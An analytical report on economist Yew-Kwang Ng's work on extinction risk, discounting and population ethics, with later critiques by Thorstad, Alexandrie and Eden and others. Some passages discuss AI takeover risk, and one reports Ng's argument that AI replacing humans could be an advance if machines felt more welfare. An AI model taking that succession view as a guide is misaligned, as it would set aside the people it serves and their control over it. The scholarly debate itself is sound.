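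Two other philosophers addressed the probability of disaster. Gregory Kavka, who wrote about nuclear deterrence, proposed in 1980 that when people can judge only which of several disasters is more likely, it can be rational to choose the option that makes disaster least likely. This resembles Ng's extreme caution, although Kavka did not derive it from the welfare of future generations. From 1989 Leslie developed the doomsday argument, according to which a very long future for humanity would place us among the first humans who will ever live. That would be surprising, so our position is some evidence that humanity will end soon. Leslie's argument concerns how likely extinction is, whereas Ng took the probability as given and considered its implications.

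Even the economic parts of Ng's argument had precedents. In 1979, Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal had used the chance of extinction to justify discounting future welfare. Baum's bibliography includes a 1974 article in which Tjalling Koopmans modelled a society living on a resource that will run out and showed that discounting makes the society choose to end sooner.

Ng added a way to decide how much benefit would justify a small increase in extinction risk. Schell's infinite stake rules out every gamble, and a government can't make that decision from Sagan's total or Parfit's comparison. Ng combined survival probabilities and growth in welfare into one sum and asked whether it was finite. If it is, a large enough finite benefit can justify the added risk. His proof has the gap described earlier, but he saw more clearly than any of the writers above that the choice between being "very" and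 "extremely" cautious depends on whether the sum is finite.

Wiblin's word "independently" also needs qualifying. Effective altruism did not exist in 1991, so Ng cannot have taken the argument from it. But he knew the philosophy that the movement later drew on. He had written a defence of utilitarianism with Peter Singer in 1981, and his 1989 paper on future generations was a response to Parfit's book, which ends with the passage on extinction. It would be surprising if he had missed that passage. Ng and the effective altruists thus relied partly on the same authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence for their shared conclusions than two separate discoveries would be.

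There is little sign that existential risk scholars got the argument from Ng. Bostrom's references lead back to Leslie and Parfit. John Broome, whom Ng thanked in 1991, also commented on *Astronomical Waste* and could have passed the idea on, but there is no evidence that he did. Ng's 2018 lecture, however, takes its definition of existential risk and its critical phase from Bostrom.

### Climate change or AI first?

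Ng's new audience agreed with him about the value of preventing extinction but disagreed about which threats are most dangerous. The lecture discussed nuclear war, climate change and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ng ranked climate change above AI, while Ord ranked AI above climate change in *The Precipice* (2020). The right-hand column below, which is not from Ord, applies Ng's formula, assuming constant welfare, an annual background risk of 0.01% and that each catastrophe would mean extinction.

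| Source of risk | Ord's probability of existential catastrophe within a century | Cost in years of present welfare |
|---|---|---|
| AI with harmful goals | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 330 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

Ord warned that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if he had overstated the risk from AI threefold and understated the risk from climate change threefold, the risk from AI would still be eleven times greater. His figures also cover more than extinction, since he counts a world in which people survive under the permanent control of machines as an existential catastrophe. But Ng and Ord disagree about the level of risk as well as the ranking. Ng's ceiling of 0.01% a year allows about a 1% chance of extinction per century from all causes together, a tenth of the risk Ord assigns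 to AI alone.

Ng gave no probability for AI and only rough numbers for climate change. In the lecture he thought imminent extinction very unlikely. A week later he told Wiblin that some environmental scientists considered it almost certain without action in the next fifty years, and he mentioned 80% or 90% before arguing that even 0.1% would be unacceptable. He based his case for putting climate change first on side effects and on doubts about whether machines can have goals, rather than on these figures.

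Cutting emissions also reduces pollution, so it does good even if warming would never have caused extinction. Ng thought cutting emissions was 99.999% likely to have good effects in the medium term. Warnings about AI, by contrast, might lead to premature regulation and delay large benefits. Wiblin objected that risks such as AI and new diseases receive less attention than climate change, so extra work on them might achieve more. Ng replied that he needed to learn more and could be persuaded.

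By Ng's own method, though, side effects can settle only a close contest. Suppose that climate policy raised everyone's welfare by 1% for a century, through cleaner air and the like. That is worth one year of present welfare, as much as removing a 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction. If work on AI could reduce extinction risk by even slightly more than that beyond what climate policy achieves, it would come first. The worry about regulation meets the same difficulty, since a utilitarian with Ng's premises should accept a long delay for a small gain in safety, as Bostrom had argued. (Ng was not alone in valuing the benefits of AI. In 2002 Bostrom had counted superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers.)

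Ng's other argument concerned consciousness. He said the intelligence of the AI systems of 2018, and of their more advanced successors, was no different from a pocket calculator's, because their programs controlled everything they did. In his view, a chess program has a goal only in an extended sense, and real preferences and intentions might require a mind. He expected machines to need at least many centuries to acquire feelings, if they ever could. He also borrowed the journalist Michael Chorost's more hopeful idea that beings who reason better than humans do would become more benevolent.

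The standard reply is that a system can pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything. A chess program defeats its opponent whether or not it wants to win. Ng reported this reply in the lecture and granted that a badly programmed system might have "motivation" in the way a guided missile does. He expected people to handle such cases more easily, as they handle accidents and misused tools. But a missile cannot improve its own design, and Ng had accepted a page earlier that an AI able to do so might become vastly superior to us in a short time. The hope that such an AI would be benevolent does not help either, because if an unconscious machine cannot want anything, good moral reasoning will not make it want to be kind.

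Progress in AI since 2018 has weakened his premises about what machines can do, but has not settled the question of machine feelings. By late 2026 AI systems could write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, including some of the work of developing new AI, so the comparison with a pocket calculator no longer fits their abilities.

Ng's most unusual claim was that it might be good for AI to replace humans. If machines could feel, they might in time enjoy far more welfare than people, and he asked whether their taking over should "not be regarded as an advance", as we regard the rise of humans from apes. He suggested that altruistic apes should not have prevented that rise. He concluded that we should stop an AI that would reduce welfare overall and let one take over if it would increase it. This follows from hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts happiness equally whoever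 has it. Existential risk scholarship leaves some room for this view, since the definition Ng quoted from Bostrom refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human.

The two conditions in Ng's conclusion are hard to tell apart in practice. *Existential Risks* includes a scenario in which competition favours the most productive beings, and the winners have no consciousness. For Ng this would be as bad as extinction, since a universe of machines without feelings contains no welfare. He also thought that philosophers had failed for thousands of years to explain how mind relates to matter. Until someone does, people asked to make way for a happier successor could not reliably check that it was happy.

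## Challenges from background risk, population models and population ethics, 2020 to 2026

Ng had noticed that a higher probability of extinction can make people less willing to reduce it, because the future they would save is less likely to last. The philosopher David Thorstad built a general objection on this effect in *High risk, low reward* (2023), though he does not discuss Ng in the main text. Many existential risk scholars believe both that the risk this century is high, say 20%, and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second.

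### A risk cut that lasts one century

Thorstad's simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

This equals four centuries of present welfare at a risk of 20%, and 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1%. Suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The probability of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, or v/r in all. The value of the action is therefore

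fr × v/r = fv

Halving the risk is worth half a century of present welfare whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, because the starting level cancels out. Removing all of the risk is worth only one century of present welfare, and cutting it by one trillionth is worth less than one year of one person's life.

Ng's 1991 formula has the same consequence because it also assumes a constant risk. At δ = 0.01%, removing all extinction risk for a hundred years and then letting it return is worth exactly 100 years of present welfare. That still justifies large sacrifices, since giving up 1% of a century's welfare is worthwhile if it removes more than 1% of that century's risk. But the gain is far from astronomical, and it depends on the level of risk afterwards. Removing Ord's 1-in-10 risk from AI would be worth 1,000 years of present welfare with Ng's background risk, but only 60 years if Ord's total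 risk of 1 in 6 recurred every century.

Thorstad also lets the value of a century grow. If that value rises with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries when the risk is 20% and about 50,000 centuries when the risk is 0.2%. The case for reducing risk is therefore strongest for people who are optimistic about survival. Ng was fairly optimistic, since his upper limit for δ implies a risk of about 1% a century.

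In Ng's 2011 simulation, strong climate policy lowers the annual extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points from year 100 onwards, and the results depend greatly on whether this cut is permanent. The table below, calculated for this report from Ng's formulas, shows what happens if the cut ends in year 200. Unlike Ng's original calculation, it counts each period's welfare only if humanity has survived the earlier periods.

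| Expected welfare | Business as usual (Case 1) | Strong policy (Case 3), cut ends in year 200 | Strong policy (Case 3), permanent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–100 | 107.9 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Years 100–200 | 93.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| After year 200 | 3,083.0 | 3,114.0 | 4,691.2 |
| Total | 3,284.8 | 3,293.4 | 4,870.5 |

The advantage of strong policy falls from 48% to 0.3%, or about 9 units in 3,285. A temporary cut makes humanity about one percentage point more likely to reach year 200, which adds 31 units, but lower consumption subtracts 22. Carrying forward the growth in welfare as well raises the advantage to about 65 units in 9,625, which is still under 1%.

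Thorstad doubts that anything people do today could lower the risk in very distant centuries. Climate policy is a better candidate than most because warming lasts for thousands of years. But it lowers the risk permanently only if later generations never remove the danger themselves, and Ng conceded in the same article that people might solve climate change within a century or so. He still thought the precaution worthwhile. In his simulation, though, such a solution would end the advantage of having cut emissions, because the society that cut them and the one that did not would then be equally safe.

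In a footnote to *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019), the philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo faulted Ng's 2016 article for mentioning only extinction. He argued that δ should cover every outside event after which a policy no longer makes a difference. An invention that ends the climate threat is such an event, so the later benefits of a permanent cut should have a higher δ than Ng gave them. The criticism is weaker for a policy that prevents extinction outright, because little except a later extinction could cancel the difference between having descendants and having none.

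### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad accepts that reducing risk could have astronomical value if humanity is in a "time of perils", a short period of high risk before a much safer future. His figures below show the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of present welfare. He assumes a risk of 20% a century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
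|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Ng had moved towards this view by 2018, having assumed the reverse in his 2011 simulation, where annual risk rose over time. But his ceiling for δ corresponds to the top row, where even a short dangerous period gives a modest result. The result is much larger only if the later risk falls far below that ceiling.

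Thorstad finds the arguments for such a fall inconclusive. Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 a century, and an engineered disease or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars too. Thorstad takes more seriously a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which rich societies spend ever more on safety, because extra consumption adds little to their welfare and they have more to lose. This is close to Ng's contrast between marginal and total utility. Thorstad objects first that consumption causes the danger in the model, whereas pessimists mostly blame technology, and second that real societies may not spend their resources optimally. Consumption does cause climate change, Ng's main concern, so only the second objection applies there in full.

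*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the EA Forum, replies to Thorstad partly by citing Ng's view that Stern's extinction rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should settle much closer to Ng's, because they should average the value of the future under each rate rather than the rates themselves. At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare, and at 0.01% it is worth 10,000. The average is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.018%.

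The post also points out that some dangers come only once. Superintelligent AI, for example, may kill everyone when it arrives, but that risk may not persist if people survive. More generally, the post suggests a 5% or 10% probability, which its author admits is a guess, that some development will secure humanity's long-term survival. Even a 5% chance of the best case in Thorstad's table is worth eight centuries, eighty times what his constant-risk model allows. To avoid this result, Thorstad would have to show that a time of perils is very unlikely, not just that the arguments for it are inconclusive. If the 5% is a chance of surviving for ever, expected welfare is infinite and Ng's 1991 problem returns.

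### Extinction risk and impatience

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reached a different pessimistic conclusion in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025). Their model separates M, the probability in each period that humanity dies out, from m, the probability that an individual dies. A selfish person discounts future welfare for both. Someone who cares as much about descendants as about himself can ignore m if births replace deaths, because a family member will still be alive to benefit. Having children doesn't protect against extinction, so with a constant population each period's welfare counts for 1 − M times as much as the previous period's.

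This is Ng's uncertainty discount, and the condition that keeps the total finite is also his. If population grows at rate n, (1 − M)(1 + n) must be less than 1, just as Ng required δ to exceed the growth rate of welfare. Growiec and Prettner note that a very low extinction risk may violate the condition, but they do not pursue the problem or cite Ng.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to see extinction as more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Ng's answer to much the same puzzle about low-lying islands, that the purpose of the investment is to lower the risk, applies here too. They allow an exception for measures that people believe will reduce the risk. But anyone who invests in preventing extinction presumably believes this, so the exception covers most of the cases that the paradox concerns. Their argument better explains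 why people who doubt that prevention is possible neglect it.

### Would population recover?

Alexandrie and Eden raise a demographic objection. Their 2025 chapter began as a working paper, *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), which mentions Ng only in passing. They accept for the sake of argument that every good life counts equally, whenever it is lived, but they question the assumption that population would recover from any catastrophe short of extinction.

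Alexandrie and Eden imagine policymakers who care only about people alive now, and who have spread their spending so that an extra dollar saves the same number of current lives whichever risk it goes to. A donor who cares about all generations should then look for catastrophes whose long-run effects are large relative to their immediate effects. To measure this, Alexandrie and Eden divide the share of all present and future lives lost in a catastrophe by the share of present lives lost. Extinction scores 1, because both shares are 100%. A catastrophe that halves the population scores close to zero if the population soon recovers, but 1 if it stays at half of what it would have been.

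Whether numbers recover depends on how survivors decide to have children:

- If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and population stays proportionally lower. A war that killed 99% of humanity would then cost 99% of the future, which reverses Parfit's claim that the last 1% matters most.
- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit population. Survivors have more land each, so they can afford more children, and numbers climb back to the limit.
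- In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh children against consumption. A shortage of workers raises wages, which makes people richer but also makes time spent raising children more expensive. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the second effect dominates when more than about 13% of people die, so the eventual loss is proportionally larger than the initial one. They warn against relying on these figures.

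Their more robust result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital in the same proportion. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of its capital, each surviving worker would have as much capital as before. Wages would stay the same, so in standard models birth rates would too, and the population would remain 50% lower permanently.

The same reasoning works in reverse. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, and providing the capital to match costs about $40,000, so spending $100 this way permanently adds about 0.0022 of a person to a population of eight billion. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, this adds 275 billion lives, over a thousand times the figure that the longtermist philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give for spending $100 on preventing pandemics. Alexandrie and Eden offer the scheme to show that preventing extinction may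 not be the only way to have a lasting effect, not as a recommendation. They concede that the calculation assumes today's economics of family life will hold indefinitely.

Ng's 1991 point that reachable matter must eventually limit growth suggests an objection, because a population at that limit would return to it after a disaster, as in the Malthusian model. Futures with 10²⁴ people seem especially likely to be limited in this way. Alexandrie and Eden agree that their challenge is weaker if resources will eventually limit population, and stronger if birth rates stay low, as they are now in many high- and middle-income countries. They add that in a resource-limited world, preventing a permanent loss of farmland would also have a lasting effect. Spending on pandemic preparedness also poses a difficulty because it reduces the risk of mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks together, so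 donors may not be able to choose between these risks as neatly as the model requires.

The challenge leaves Ng's claim about consumption intact, since saving humanity may be worth as much as he thought. It does count against his 2018 view that preventing extinction should come first. But it may strengthen his case for climate policy, because warming that permanently reduced farmland and population could matter almost as much, in proportion, as extinction.

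### Theory X and the Repugnant Conclusion

Population ethicists disagree about whether more good lives make the world better. Parfit hoped to find a "Theory X" that would compare populations of different sizes without implying the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. In 1989 Ng proved that no theory can meet all of Parfit's requirements, because two plausible principles together imply the Repugnant Conclusion. The Mere Addition Principle holds that adding people with worthwhile lives, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse. Non-Antiegalitarianism holds that if two outcomes have the same number of people, the one with more total welfare and a more equal distribution is better.

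An illustration, with numbers that are not Ng's, starts with ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each and adds ten trillion people with a welfare of 0.5. The larger population is no worse, by Mere Addition. Its average welfare is just under 0.6. Giving everyone 0.6 raises the average slightly and makes welfare equal, which is an improvement by Non-Antiegalitarianism. So about ten trillion people with lives barely worth living are better than the original ten billion. Repeating the steps with more people and lower welfare brings the final level as close to zero as one likes.

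Ng accepted the conclusion and adopted the total view for impartial comparisons. But he allowed people to be partial to themselves when their own interests are at stake, and offered a compromise, Theory X′, for such cases. It ranks outcomes by number-dampened total utility:

f(n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

Here n is the number of people, u₁ to uₙ are their levels of welfare, and f(n) rises more slowly than n. Setting f(n) = n gives the total view, while a constant f gives the average view. If f has an upper limit, the formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose f is 10 billion for a population of 10 billion and can never exceed 20 billion. The happy population scores 1,000 billion, while a population whose members each have a welfare of 1 can never score more than 20 billion, however large it is.

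Population ethicists have used and criticised this formula for decades. In *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* (2000), Gustaf Arrhenius credited Thomas Hurka with the idea and Ng and Theodore Sider with making it precise, and noted that Theory X′ behaves like the average view when populations are large. The theory therefore leads to what Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. When f has levelled off, adding ten billion people with a welfare of 1 to the ten billion happy people lowers the average from 100 to 50.5. Adding one billion people with a welfare of −10 lowers it only to 90, so the theory ranks adding the people who suffer as better.

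In *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (2021), Bossert, Cato and Kamaga showed that, under a mild extra condition, a much wider class of theories must imply at least one of the two conclusions. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (2021), Spears and Stefánsson added that, under plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the whole human population, past and future, such theories still imply results that opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion should find repugnant. These criticisms are less serious for Ng than for philosophers who treat number-dampening as a true account of which outcomes are better, because he used it only as a concession to self-interest and kept the total view for ethics proper.

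Longtermists have since moved some way towards Ng's attitude to the Repugnant Conclusion. He was one of 29 authors, with Greaves, MacAskill, Ord and Broome, of *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a statement that the journal *Utilitas* published in 2021. It cites his 1989 proof and makes three claims:

- Implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to make a theory of population ethics inadequate.
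- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.
- Other properties of a theory matter too and may prove decisive.

The statement takes no position on whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true or whether the total view is correct, so Ng signed something much weaker than he had argued for in 1989.

### Extinction without the total view

Ng said in 2011 that his case for preventing catastrophe holds even if one maximises average welfare. This is true in his model because it averages welfare over the people alive in each year and then adds up the years, so extinction still removes every later year. Even if neither population growth nor new technology raised welfare after year 200, the permanent cut in risk in his simulation would make the years after that worth about a third more.

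The answer changes if one averages welfare over everyone who ever lives. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 1, and that a trillion more will live with an average welfare of 2. Survival then raises the overall average from 1 to 1.91. With ten trillion future people it would be 1.99, so making the future ten times as large adds only 0.08. If future people were less happy than past people, survival would lower the average, and extinction would be better by this standard. Ng could reply that he expected future people to be much happier, but his case would then depend on that forecast.

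Most of the argument fails on narrow person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Never being born harms nobody on these views, so only the harm to people alive when extinction comes counts. If people alive today have forty years left on average, their expected loss from a one-off 0.1% risk of immediate extinction is about two weeks of present welfare. On the total view, with δ = 0.01%, the expected loss is ten years. The gain in Ng's simulation would also disappear, because it comes after year 200, from generations that would otherwise never exist.

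One could defend Ng by appealing to uncertainty about which view is correct. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, considered weighting each theory's valuation by the probability that the theory is true. They showed that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours the total view and critical-level views, which count a life as adding value only if its welfare exceeds some fixed level, even if one thinks these views improbable. Someone who gave the total view a probability of 10%, and a narrow person-affecting view the rest, would put the loss from the 0.1% risk at about one year. This calculation assumes that the two theories measure value on a common scale. It also lets the theory with the largest stakes determine the result, much as a small chance of an infinite future does. Critical-level views do not reliably help Ng either,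 because they count a future whose people fall below the critical level as a loss.

Greaves and MacAskill defend longtermism differently in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), arguing that it does not depend on the total view because people can also try to improve the lives that will be lived in the far future, for example by influencing how powerful AI develops. This argument may persuade someone who sees no loss in the absence of future people, but it gives them a reason to improve the future rather than Ng's reason to prevent human extinction.
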